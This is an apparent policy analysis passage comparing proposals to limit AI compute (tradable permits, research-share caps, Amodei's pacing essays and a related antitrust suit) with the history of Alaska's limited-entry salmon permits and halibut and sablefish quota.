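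Christoph gives no formula for dividing up the first permits. He mentions auctions and would spend the revenue on auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them. An auction would require a new developer to pay for permits before it earned anything from its model.

The cap allows more compute as the average multiplier falls. With 1,000 permits in total, developers could use 1,000 units of compute at an average multiplier of 1, and 2,000 units at 0.5. Better safeguards would therefore allow more training, including by newcomers, unless the regulator withdrew permits to compensate.

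Christoph expects trading to move scarce compute to its most valuable uses. Hahn's work on market power suggests that a few large developers could instead keep much of their initial allocation. Christoph acknowledges other problems, including that developers might split up training runs to stay below the threshold. He also notes that the EU's carbon permit price crashed because it issued too many permits at first, and that the scheme worked better only after regulators tightened the cap. If regulators also issued too many compute permits at first and the price crashed, an early review would find cheap permits and little effect on entry.

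### Tradable permits for serving customers

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes restricting the inference (running finished models) that companies do for customers, but not training. Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete. Each year a governing body would give free allowances to every company whose computing exceeded a set amount. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years.

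The allocation formula comes from existing carbon markets:

A = O × B × C

A is the company's allowance, measured in electricity. O is its output, measured as the number of operations it performs. B is a benchmark for electricity use per operation. C is an assistance factor, which the regulator could set at 1 for everyone, or raise for a company that used clean energy and lower for one that had broken the rules or acted as a monopolist.

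The table applies the formula to three invented companies, with B and C both equal to 1.

| Company | Operations | Electricity used per operation | Allowance | Electricity needed | Left to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, efficient | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Small, efficient | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Small, inefficient | 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 11 | None; must buy 1 |

The formula favours companies that already do a lot of computing. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances as unfair, because a company like OpenAI might have to turn users away. But a small company gains on a large one only if it uses less electricity per operation, and large companies can more easily afford the newest chips. A company below the size threshold would receive no allowances to sell, which would exclude many of the academics and start-ups the scheme is supposed to help.

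Fast-growing companies could also run short of allowances. Bornstein and Bedi cite the EU's use of a two-year average as one way to measure output. Suppose a newcomer performs 10 units of computing one year and 30 the next, then needs 90 in the third. Allowances equal to its average of 20 would cover 22% of its needs. An established company that went from 100 units to 150 and then needed 225 would have an average of 125, which would cover 56%. The newcomer would have to buy a much larger share of its allowances.

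Measuring output in operations also creates a problem when algorithms improve. If a company finds an algorithm that answers the same questions with half the operations, it can sell its spare allowances at first, but its free allowance halves once the average catches up. Bornstein and Bedi's main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that saved computing through this kind of improvement.

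Despite its name, the scheme may not cap total allowances. Companies' allowances grow with the computing they do, unless the benchmark falls enough to offset that growth. If inference grew as fast as the world's AI compute recently has, to 2.6 times its previous level each year in H100-equivalents, the benchmark would have to fall by 62% a year to keep total allowances constant. If it fell more slowly, allowances might stay plentiful and cheap, and the scheme would have little effect on who could enter.

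Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company in their model does less computing under the scheme. The company wants better performance, which increases with the amount of computing x, but each unit costs a. Its best choice is x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1)), where k describes how quickly performance improves. If allowances sell at a price b, each unit of computing also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold, so the cost per unit rises to a + b. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company chooses 10 units without the scheme and 5 units when b is 0.03.

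The size of a company's free allowance has no effect on how much compute it chooses to use. For example, a company with an allowance for 8 units sells 3, another with an allowance for 2 buys 3, and both end up using 5. The initial allocation affects only who pays whom. This result depends on the model's assumption that no company can influence the permit price.

The scheme would also give companies a reason to move chips from serving customers to developing stronger models, because it would not restrict training. People who want to control the pace of frontier development generally want chips to move the other way.

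### A cap on the share used for research

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has proposed limiting how much compute companies spend on making AI more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that each company should spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so they would gain little by passing off other work as safety research.

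Larsen and Dean (2026) followed in November with *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes a single limit, such as 15%, on the share of compute used for capabilities research. Each company would log the jobs running on its chips, classify them and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably not enough, and would use the year to prepare a more lasting system.

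A cap on the share of its compute that a lab may use for research affects competition very differently from a cap on the amount. Suppose three labs have 100, 40 and 10 units of compute and each uses 60% for research.

| Lab | Total compute | Research now | With a 15% cap | With an absolute cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 60 | 15 | 10 |
| Medium | 40 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Small | 10 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
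| **Total** | **150** | **90** | **22.5** | **26** |
| **HHI of research compute** | | **5,200** | **5,200** | **3,491** |

The two caps cut total research by similar amounts, but the large lab still does ten times as much research as the small one under the 15% cap, compared with less than twice as much under the absolute cap. If every lab then doubled its total compute and still wanted to use 60% of it for research, the 15% cap would allow them 30, 12 and 3 units, while the absolute cap would limit each lab to 10.

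The labs' speeds of progress would differ less than these figures suggest. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models research speed as rising with the square root of research compute. If the labs start with equally good models, the large lab initially progresses about 3.2 times as fast as the small one. The 15% cap halves both speeds, so the ratio stays the same. The absolute cap reduces it to 1.3. However, Gan also assumes that better models do research faster, so a lab that was ahead when the cap began would keep some of its advantage.

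The absolute cap looks less favourable to the small lab if the large lab uses its spare compute to serve customers. The 15% cap leaves the three labs with 85, 34 and 8.5 units for customers, and the absolute cap leaves them with 90, 30 and 4. The large lab could therefore serve over 22 times as many customers as the small one under the absolute cap, compared with ten times as many under the 15% cap. An absolute cap would also give large labs a reason to split into separate companies, so it would need a rule that counted affiliates together, as the FRONTIER Act's financial tests do.

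The 15% cap creates a problem for labs without many customers. A lab that wants 10 units of compute for research needs about 17 in total if it may use 60% of its compute for research, but about 67 if it may use only 15%. It must sell the other 57, rent them out or leave them idle. An established company has customers for that capacity, but a new lab may not. Exempting small labs would only postpone the problem.

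Because Google owns far more compute than its laboratory uses, the way a cap defines a company's compute could matter even more than the percentage it sets. Based on figures for the end of 2025, a cap of 15% of everything a company owned or used would let Google devote 750,000 H100-equivalents to research and OpenAI 255,000. If only the laboratory's own use counted, Google's limit would fall to 240,000.

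Compute for extra safety research also has to come from some other use. Gan finds that customers lose less service if it comes from capabilities research, once such research uses more than about 64% of a lab's compute. He cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers. The result depends heavily on his assumptions, including how well chips freed from research can serve customers.

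Leicht objects to input limits mainly because they seem fairly easy to game. Larsen and Dean admit that many jobs would be hard to classify. For example, they would count a project that made a model both safer and more capable as capabilities research. IFP, a think tank, proposes a conditional version, in which companies would face pressure to move compute away from automated AI research only after that research passed a risk threshold. Until then, an input limit would not change the balance between labs.

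*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's more ambitious proposal, would pace AI through an international agreement that includes registering AI chips. It claims that the plan would spread frontier capacity more widely. A register would help officials find out who owned the chips, which they would need to know to enforce a limit on any one owner. But registration alone would not move chips to other owners, so capacity would spread only if governments added limits or allocations that did. The countries and companies with the most chips would have the most reason to resist those measures.

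### Amodei's speed limit

The dispute over pacing AI development became much more public on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

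In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators could support what Leicht calls safety gates. He also wants a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader power to pace the frontier.

The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help develop later ones. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, and it exempts safety work. The company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

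A waiting period could narrow the gap between labs if the law, like Anthropic's rule, covered only models that advanced the frontier. Amodei thinks the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 90-day wait could therefore erase most of the leader's advantage while a lab just behind it carried on. If every new model had to wait, the labs would stay in roughly the same order.

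Lifland and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which a company could automate AI research only with models that had finished training a set time earlier, for example at least nine months. An established lab would already have such models, but a new lab would have none of its own for its first nine months. It would have to use someone else's or rely more on human researchers.

### The charge of a cartel

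Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably to Amodei's first essay the day it appeared. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

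The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees at several labs, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026). They see it as a sign that the coordination began before September. Public agreement with an essay is much weaker evidence than a contract, but competitors can break antitrust law without signing a contract.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A compute cap passed by Congress would therefore avoid their main objection. It would also restrict new competitors more than a private agreement would, because a law can bind newcomers that never agreed to slow down.

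Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem in his first essay, which asked the US government to mediate safety discussions between labs or to issue "a narrow waiver" allowing some of them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that existing protections for joint research would only partly cover such agreements. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building defences against competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request a ruse.

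Some smaller companies fear regulation more than a private agreement. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that if regulation targets labs with large legal teams, those labs will write the rules and keep others out. He also thinks Amodei has neglected the danger of giving officials the power to shut down AI development. Rules for frontier labs alone would not apply to a company like Argil unless it reached the frontier, when it would have to follow rules its rivals had helped to write.

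The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the fixed-cost argument against Amodei's proposals and questions whether the evaluators would be independent. It reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years for evaluation. An evaluator with a contract that size has a reason to keep its client happy. But a company also takes a risk when it pays for outside scrutiny and gives evaluators the right to publish unfavourable findings.

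Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) finds Amodei's offer to admit evaluators credible because Anthropic would give up money, secrecy and freedom to manage. His other two steps would restrict his competitors as well. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A rule that slowed every lab equally would help preserve that lead.

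Amodei argues for binding competitors because voluntary action would miss labs unwilling to cooperate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz adds that Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum and opposes a broad override of state laws. That fits poorly with the idea that he wants one weak national rule to protect Anthropic, though stricter rules could protect it too. Leicht argues that pacing could benefit even people who dislike regulation. If AI develops too fast, he says, politicians may panic and shut down labs or take control of the industry.

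The AI Futures Project's cap could lower prices in the short run, because labs would move compute from research to customers, whereas a conventional cartel raises prices by selling less. In the three-lab example, the compute serving customers would rise from 60 units to as much as 127.5. Subscribers might get cheaper or faster service from today's models but have to wait longer for better ones, and that wait is the loss the lawsuit emphasises.

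The labs have shown little sign so far of slowing down together. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. At the end of November, Anthropic announced a pause in general releases of new frontier models. If Google keeps going while Anthropic waits, Anthropic will lose some of its lead.

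## Alaska's salmon fishing permits since 1975

Since 1975, Alaska has limited entry to its salmon fisheries through permits held by individuals. It has published about fifty years of records on who holds them, which makes the permits one of the best available tests of how such a system changes ownership.

### The rules and their purposes

Alaska's constitution originally prohibited any exclusive right to fish in the state's waters. In the 1960s salmon returns were poor, fishers' revenue was falling and more fishers were coming from other states, according to *Rural is not a proxy*, a study of Native permit holders (Donkersloot and Agli, 2024). Voters amended the constitution in 1972 so that the state could limit entry to conserve fish and to "prevent economic distress among fishermen and those dependent upon them". The legislature passed the Limited Entry Act the next year.

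The Act gave the first permits to the people who would suffer most without one. A points system measured how much each applicant had fished in the past and how much they depended on fishing for a living. This was grandfathering based on need as well as past use. Applicants who would have suffered only minor hardship received permits they could never transfer.

Only a natural person may hold a permit, which keeps canneries and other companies from buying up the fleet. A holder may not lease the permit, so its income should go to a person who fishes. A holder also may not pledge it as security for most loans, which protects families from losing their permits to private creditors. The Act makes an exception for two lenders, the state's loan programme and the Commercial Fishing and Agriculture Bank, which have foreclosed on permits 358 times.

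The most disputed rule let holders transfer their permits freely. The legislature could not leave permits with their first holders indefinitely, so it needed a way to pass them on. Free transfer let parents give permits to their children and let fishers enter or leave when it suited them, without officials having to choose each new holder. Opponents feared that isolated villages would gradually lose their permits. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1983.

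The ban on leasing has been hard to enforce. The Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission, which runs the system, suspects that some reported gifts of permits are really leases. Gifts made up 21.5% of reported transfers in the late 1970s and 33% from 1980 to 2024, according to the commission's *Changes in the Distribution of Alaska's Commercial Fisheries Entry Permits*.

### Who holds the permits

Limited entry began in 19 salmon fisheries and had spread to 66 fisheries by the end of 2024, including some for herring, crab and shrimp. Salmon still accounts for 78% of the permits. The commission classifies permit holders by where they live, and counts them as "local" if they live near the fishery their permit covers.

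| Holder's home | Permits when first issued | Permits at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rural Alaska, local to the fishery | 8,444 (50.8%) | 5,642 (41.4%) |
| Rural Alaska, elsewhere | 758 (4.6%) | 1,024 (7.5%) |
| Urban Alaska | 4,367 (26.3%) | 3,816 (28.0%) |
| Outside Alaska | 2,972 (17.9%) | 3,070 (22.5%) |
| Other or unknown | 79 (0.5%) | 91 (0.7%) |
| **Total** | **16,620** | **13,643** |

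The number of permits fell mainly because non-transferable ones ended when their holders died or stopped renewing them. Rural locals lost a third of their permits, while the number held outside Alaska hardly changed.

On average, 8.1% of transferable permits changed hands each year. The rate peaked at 13.3% in 1978 and was 5.4% in 2024. By the end of 1984, the first holders had passed on more than half of the transferable permits, and by 2024 they had passed on about 90%. Many of today's holders therefore paid for their permits and would lose money if the state abolished the limit, a problem Tullock called the transitional gains trap.

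Rural locals lost a permit when its holder transferred it to someone elsewhere, moved away with it, or had it cancelled. The main cause of these losses changed over time, as totals of the Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission's yearly figures show.

| Net change in permits held by rural locals | 1975 to 1984 | 1985 to 2024 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | −543 | +467 | −76 |
| Holders moving | −2 | −1,583 | −1,585 |
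| Cancellations | −18 | −852 | −870 |

These causes account for all but about 270 of the permits that rural locals lost. A review in 1985 would have attributed nearly all of the loss to transfers. Over the next forty years, rural locals gained permits through transfers, but they lost more than three times as many because holders moved away.

Most of those gains through transfers came between 1997 and 2005, when salmon permits were cheap. Prices had fallen from a peak around 1990. The average price of a drift gillnet permit in Prince William Sound, in 2024 dollars, fell from $380,400 in 1990 to $60,500 in 2003. The timing suggests that high prices had been keeping rural buyers out, though other things also changed in those years.

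Moving also explains why the share of permits held outside Alaska rose. People outside the state transferred 291 more permits to Alaskans than they received from them. But Alaskans who left took their permits with them, which added 947 permits to the out-of-state total after subtracting those that people moving to Alaska brought in.

### Bristol Bay

Bristol Bay, in southwest Alaska, has the world's largest and most valuable wild salmon fishery. About 77% of the region's roughly 7,000 residents are Alaska Native. Some fishers use drift nets from boats up to 32 feet long, while others anchor nets at the shore, which costs less. The state issues separate permits for the two methods.

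| Permits held by Bristol Bay residents | Drift nets | Set nets |
|---|---|---|
| First issued | 712 | 660 |
| Net change from transfers | −330 | −145 |
| Net change from holders moving | −92 | −170 |
| Net change from cancellations | +4 | −40 |
| Held at the end of 2024 | 286 | 301 |

The rows do not add up exactly because the commission's records do not account for a dozen permits. Residents have lost 57% of their permits, and their share of all Bristol Bay permits has fallen from 47% to 21%. Transfers account for about four-fifths of the drift permits they lost. For set-net permits, residents moving away was a slightly larger cause than transfers.

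These transfers include gifts and inheritances as well as sales. Of the 330 drift permits that residents lost through transfers, a net 111 went out of state and the rest went to other Alaskans. But most of the set-net permits that residents transferred went out of state.

The split between transfers and moves can mislead in individual cases. If a fisher in Dillingham gives a permit to a daughter in Anchorage, the village loses it by transfer even though the family still has it. If the fisher moves to Anchorage and then sells to someone in Seattle, the village's loss still counts as a move. The permit system may also cause some of the moves. Donkersloot and Agli cite a 2018 doctoral thesis by Meredith, which found that free transfer increased migration from villages to cities and that Bristol Bay permit sales often happened "under duress".

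Bristol Bay's villages lost permits through transfers, while rural locals elsewhere in Alaska gained a net 399. Bristol Bay permits are valuable, and residents earn less per permit than outsiders do, partly because their boats are smaller and less well equipped. Some Native fishers also aim to catch enough to support village life instead of as much as they can. A permit is therefore worth more money to many outside buyers than to the resident who holds it, and those buyers can make an offer because permits are freely transferable.

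The permits' owners now live in different places, but ownership has not become concentrated. The Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission's *Number of Salmon Permit Holders Who Hold Multiple Permits* (2026) shows that only ten people had more than one Bristol Bay drift permit in 2014. If each of the 1,862 drift permits had a different holder, the Herfindahl index would be about 5, compared with roughly 1,300 for owners of AI compute. Fishing may be a little more concentrated than ownership, because two drift permit holders can work from one boat.

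### Prices, ages and village income

At first a permit cost almost nothing. By 2021 the average Bristol Bay drift permit sold for $195,400, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Western Alaska villages lose lucrative permits to outsiders* (2022). A newcomer also needs a boat and nets. Anchorage Daily News' *Report highlights how Bristol Bay locals are losing access to commercial fisheries* (2021) describes the price as a huge barrier in villages where people have little cash income.

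Borrowing to buy a permit has become less common. In 1980, 41% of buyers used their own money or other private means, 28% borrowed from the seller, 18% from the state and 12% from a bank. By 2024, 91% used their own money or other private means, and 1% borrowed from a bank. The ban on pledging permits probably contributes, because it prevents most lenders from taking the permit as security. The ban protects existing holders from creditors, but it can also make it harder for new buyers to get started.

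The average age of permit holders also rose, from 42.7 in 1975 to 53.4 in 2024, when about 42% were 60 or over and 9% were under 30. People giving up permits averaged 52 in both years, but the average age of those receiving them rose from 33 to 41.5. Turnover has slowed too, which keeps older holders in the fleet for longer.

High prices probably explain part of this delay, but they do not explain the differences between fisheries. The youngest permit holders, whose average age is 41.8, fish with set nets in Prince William Sound, where a permit cost about $200,000 in 2024. The oldest, whose average age is 72.5, are in a Norton Sound herring fishery. Both fisheries are tiny, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. But across the state, a hand-trolling permit for salmon cost only $7,100 in 2024, so anyone who couldn't afford a Bristol Bay permit could start by hand-trolling.

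When a permit holder leaves a village, the village loses much of the income from their fishing. Donkersloot and Agli report a 2021 estimate by Watson and colleagues that each dollar a fisher earns generates another 50 cents in the fisher's home community but only 7 cents in the port where the fish are landed. If someone who earns $100,000 a season moves from Dillingham to Seattle and keeps landing fish in Dillingham, the extra income their work generates in Dillingham falls from about $50,000 to $7,000, and they spend their own earnings mostly in Seattle.

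In one recent season, permit holders from outside Alaska earned $166 million of the Bristol Bay drift fleet's $284 million. Villages may lose food as well as income, because households that fish commercially tend to catch far more for their own use.

ISER (2024), a research institute at the University of Alaska Anchorage, examined how limits on access to fishing affected coastal communities between 1950 and 2023. Sealaska's *ISER report summarizes decades of research to draw sobering conclusions* also reports a survey of people connected with two Native corporations, including Sealaska. Three-quarters of respondents said these limits had caused significant crises in their communities. The survey covered halibut and sablefish quota as well as permits, so it does not isolate the effect of the permit system.

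### What limited entry did for incomes and fish

The limit on boats has held in Bristol Bay, which had 1,875 drift permits when the state first issued them and has 1,862 now. Fishers in the bay received $215 million for their 2025 catch (Saving Seafood, 2025), or about $76,500 per permit before costs, counting both drift and set-net permits. Sharing the same catch among twice as many people would have halved that average.

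Permit prices are further evidence that the system raised incomes. At an 8% discount rate, a price of $195,400 for a permanent permit makes sense if the permit brings in about $15,600 a year beyond a normal return. In slides for the legislature, the Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission valued all the state's limited entry permits at $740 million, or about $54,000 each. Much of that benefit went to earlier holders rather than later buyers, as in Tullock's trap.

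Buyers also risked heavy losses. A drift permit in Prince William Sound cost $380,400 in 1990 and had lost 84% of its value by 2003, even though the state had not abolished the permits. The price recovered to $293,800 in 2014, then fell to $74,700 in 2024. A young fisher who borrowed at either peak could have owed more than the permit was worth a few years later.

The effect on fish stocks is harder to establish. Alaska's 2025 salmon catch of 194.8 million fish was the twelfth largest since 1985, according to KTOO's *Alaska’s commercial salmon harvest rebounds after ultra-low harvest last year* (2025). But limiting permits does not limit the catch, because a crew with better equipment can take more fish on the same permit. State managers protect the runs mainly by deciding when and where people may fish. Limited entry probably made that easier by keeping the fleet from growing. Ocean conditions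 and hatcheries also affect the number of salmon, and the 2025 catch was nearly twice the previous year's under the same permit system.

Some of the villages' losses also have causes outside the permit system. People leave small places for schools, health care and work, and would have done so under open entry. But under open entry, a young person who stayed could have started fishing without buying a permit from someone who had left.

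### Who lost the permits

Counting permits by place of residence can hide who has lost them. Donkersloot and Agli matched names and addresses in permit records for 1980 and 2019 with the shareholder list of the Bristol Bay Native Corporation, which Congress created in 1971 as part of a settlement of Native land claims. This let them follow Native holders wherever they lived.

| Bristol Bay permits, drift and set-net | 1980 | 2019 | Change |
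|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders living in the region | 1,001 | 531 | −47% |
| Other residents of the region | 209 | 174 | −17% |
| Shareholders living elsewhere | 146 | 185 | +27% |

Residents as a whole lost 42% of their permits, but the loss was steep among shareholders and much smaller among other residents. Shareholders accounted for 93% of the region's loss. A count by residence misses shareholders who moved and kept their permits. When they are included, the number of permits shareholders held fell by 38%, from 1,147 to 716.

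The official figures do not show women's losses. Women held 57% of set-net permits in 1980 and 35% in 2019. Nearly all of the decline was among women shareholders, who lost 179 permits, half of what they had. Other women's holdings fell from 174 permits to 172.

The study has some weaknesses. Its count of shareholders leaves out Native people who own no stock, including descendants who have not inherited any, although a preliminary check found fewer than a dozen such descendants with permits. Agli works for the corporation, which has an interest in the subject. The comparison also starts in 1980, after some of the losses. A state study found that Alaska Natives in the region held 288 fewer permits in 1983 than in 1975, a drop of 21%. The state has not repeated that study, so its regular reports still do not show how many permits Alaska Natives hold.

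### Attempts to keep permits in the villages

The state has tried to remedy this mainly by lending to permit buyers. Its loan programme financed 3,251 permit purchases between 1980 and 2024, about 13% of the total. Only 1,297 of those loans went to rural locals, around 29 a year across all 66 fisheries. Alaskans from elsewhere relied on the programme more, and it financed 27% of purchases by rural people buying into a fishery away from home, compared with 17.5% of purchases by rural locals. A loan can help an Anchorage resident buy a permit from a villager, which keeps the permit in Alaska but moves it out of the village.

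The programme has also shrunk, accounting for about 3% of purchases in 2024. Even a much larger programme would not stop borrowers from moving away later, and such moves have been the main cause of rural losses since 1985.

Other schemes have bought permits back, mostly to reduce the number of boats. In Southeast Alaska's purse seine fishery, where boats encircle salmon with a large net, three rounds of buybacks between 2008 and 2019 retired 135 of the original 419 permits. The average price of the remaining permits roughly quadrupled between 2008 and 2013, while seine permits in Prince William Sound, which had no buyback, doubled in price. The reduction in permits probably explains part of that difference. Buybacks can help the fishers who remain, but they make entry more expensive for the next generation.

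Reserving permits for residents would be more direct. From 1938 until statehood, federal rules allowed only Bristol Bay residents to fish with set nets there. Donkersloot and Agli write that the state constitution's clauses guaranteeing equal access to fish would now prohibit such a rule. They add that training, grants and changes to fishing regulations have had limited success.

A larger reform would require legislation, and perhaps another constitutional amendment. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska commercial fishing limits present a 'crisis,' many coastal residents say* (2025) reports that most state lawmakers showed little interest in changing the system.

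## Fishing quota held by companies and by owner-operators

Only individuals may hold Alaska's salmon permits, so the permits provide no evidence of what companies would have done with them. Quota for halibut and sablefish, two valuable fish caught off the same coast, allows a closer comparison of the two. Both companies and individuals received this quota when the system began in 1995, and they have held it under different rules since. Canada allows another comparison because it reserves inshore licences for working fishers on its Atlantic coast but not on its Pacific coast.

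### The rules for halibut and sablefish

A holder's quota is a share of the yearly catch limit. If the limit is 20 million pounds, a holder with 0.1% may catch 20,000 pounds that year. The government gave out the first quota free to people and companies that had owned or leased fishing boats, based on catches between 1984 and 1990, and gave none to crew members who hadn't owned or leased one.

One of the quota system's original aims was a fleet dominated by owner-operators, according to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management* (2016). The council, which designs the fishing rules for federal waters off Alaska, therefore required most quota holders to be on board while their fish were caught. It exempted the first recipients because some had employed skippers before the system began.

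| Holder | May the holder buy more quota? | Who fishes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company that received quota at the start | Until December 2014, except in Southeast Alaska | A hired skipper |
| Person who received quota at the start | Yes | The holder or a hired skipper; in Southeast Alaska, normally only the holder |
| Later buyer | Yes, after 150 days' work as fishing crew | Normally only the holder |

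These rules cover boats that deliver their catch to shore. A separate, smaller class of quota covers boats that process fish at sea. Any American company can hold this quota, and it does not require the holder to be on board.

Hiring a skipper works much like leasing out the quota, which the council has mostly prohibited since 1998. The skipper catches the fish and splits the revenue with the quota holder. To keep holders involved in the fishery, the council required anyone who hired a skipper to own at least 20% of the boat.

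Federal regulations prevent investors from buying a private company to get its quota along with the right to hire skippers indefinitely. When such a company adds a new shareholder or partner, it loses that right, and an eligible individual must take over the quota before anyone can fish it.

The regulations also generally limit each holder to between 0.5% and 1.5% of the quota, depending on the fish and the area. For sablefish the limit is 1%. Even if 100 holders each held that much, the Herfindahl index would be only 100.

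### How hired skippers spread

Hired skippers' share of the halibut catch limit rose from 13% in 1995 to 40% in 2014, and their share of the sablefish limit rose from 13% to 55%. The council had expected hired skippers to become rare as the first recipients retired and sold their quota to people who would fish in person.

This increase came mainly from individuals among the first recipients, who bought more quota and hired skippers to fish it. Companies were not the main cause, since their share of the quota fell in every area. The exemption belonged to the holder, so it covered any quota the holder bought later. The Federal Register's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2014) adds that some first recipients who had always fished for themselves also began to hire skippers, and that fewer first recipients were selling their quota and leaving.

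Keeping quota and hiring a skipper to fish it was profitable, because the holder typically kept 50% to 60% of the value of the catch and the skipper paid the crew and running costs from the rest. First recipients could also outbid newcomers for more quota, because they could borrow against their free quota and put its income towards the purchase. A study by Szymkowiak and Felthoven, cited by the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, found that a holder's odds of hiring a skipper were nearly four times as high after moving out of Alaska.

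Southeast Alaska provides a useful comparison, because individuals there could not normally hire skippers and companies could not buy more quota.

| Area | Held by companies, 1995 | Held by companies, 2014 | Caught by hired skippers, 1995 | Caught by hired skippers, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halibut, Southeast | 4.1% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Halibut, central Gulf of Alaska | 27.8% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 42.7% |
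| Halibut, western Gulf of Alaska | 39.3% | 25.3% | 21.8% | 53.2% |
| Sablefish, Southeast | 15.4% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 16.1% |
| Sablefish, central Gulf of Alaska | 46.9% | 36.2% | 15.4% | 72.8% |

The stricter rule probably explains part of the difference, but the council chose it for Southeast Alaska because owners there already did most of their own fishing.

By contrast, companies' share of the quota for boats that process fish at sea rose from 16% in 1995 to 51% in 2014. Companies gained quota where they could buy it freely and lost it where the rules favoured individuals. However, these boats are larger and more expensive, which would have favoured companies under any rules.

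Much of the growth in hired skippers came early. By 1998 they were catching 35% of the halibut and 62% of the sablefish in the central Gulf. The 1995 figures may also be unusually low, because companies had to hire skippers, yet hired skippers caught a smaller share that year than the companies' share of the quota. The council tightened the boat-ownership requirement several times, but some holders met it by owning part of a boat for only one fishing trip. The council did not move to limit the exemption itself until 2010.

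Later buyers gradually acquired most of the quota anyway. They have held a majority of the halibut quota since 2009 and held 56% of it in 2015. Alaska's state fishing permits, which holders may not lease, passed to new holders faster.

Quota also moved out of small coastal communities. According to Sealaska, the number of halibut quota owners in a group of eligible villages fell from 707 in 1995 to 235 in 2021, mainly because quota was consolidated among fewer people. A low limit on each holder's quota kept the fishery as a whole from becoming concentrated but did not keep quota in any particular village.

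### Closing the exemption

Under the 2014 rule, first recipients may not use hired skippers to fish quota they acquired after February 12, 2010, the day the council announced its concern. A later date would have given them time to buy more quota that hired skippers could fish. The council made an exception for small amounts that holders had already merged with older quota, because officials could not easily separate the two.

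The rule was much harsher on companies, because a company cannot be on board a boat. A person who had bought quota after the cut-off could go to sea and fish it, but a company could only sell it or leave it unused. Both could keep hiring skippers to fish any quota they had held by February 2010, so the old arrangement will last as long as they keep that quota.

The company Fairweather Fish and others challenged the rule in federal court. After a court order in 2016, NOAA Fisheries, which issued the rule, analyzed it further and concluded that it was consistent with the national fisheries law.

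Some holders may have switched to medical leases, which let sick or injured holders lease out their quota. These leases had usually covered less than 2% of the halibut catch limit, but in 2015, the first full year of the new rule, they covered almost 3.5%. The ageing of quota holders probably also contributed to this increase. A holder can claim the same medical condition in only two years out of five, but can then claim a different one. By 2015, 17 holders had used medical leases in six or more years.

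*Fair Shares* (2026), a critical study of American fishing quota by Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, reports that some owners meet the requirement to be on board by riding along in luxury cabins rather than fishing. Inheritance also creates absentee owners, because heirs may lease out quota for three years after a holder's death. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *December 2024 Newsletter* records a request for figures on how much quota heirs keep after that.

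### Holding limits in other American fisheries

In some other American fisheries, where companies can buy quota more easily, the limits on each holder came late or were too high to have much effect.

| Fishery | Limit on one holder | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic surfclam | 35% of the quota, or 65% of a year's catch including leased quota | Took effect 32 years after the quota system began; no holder had ever exceeded it |
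| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | About 6% for red snapper | Based on the largest first allocation; large producers exceeded the limits on ownership by leasing |
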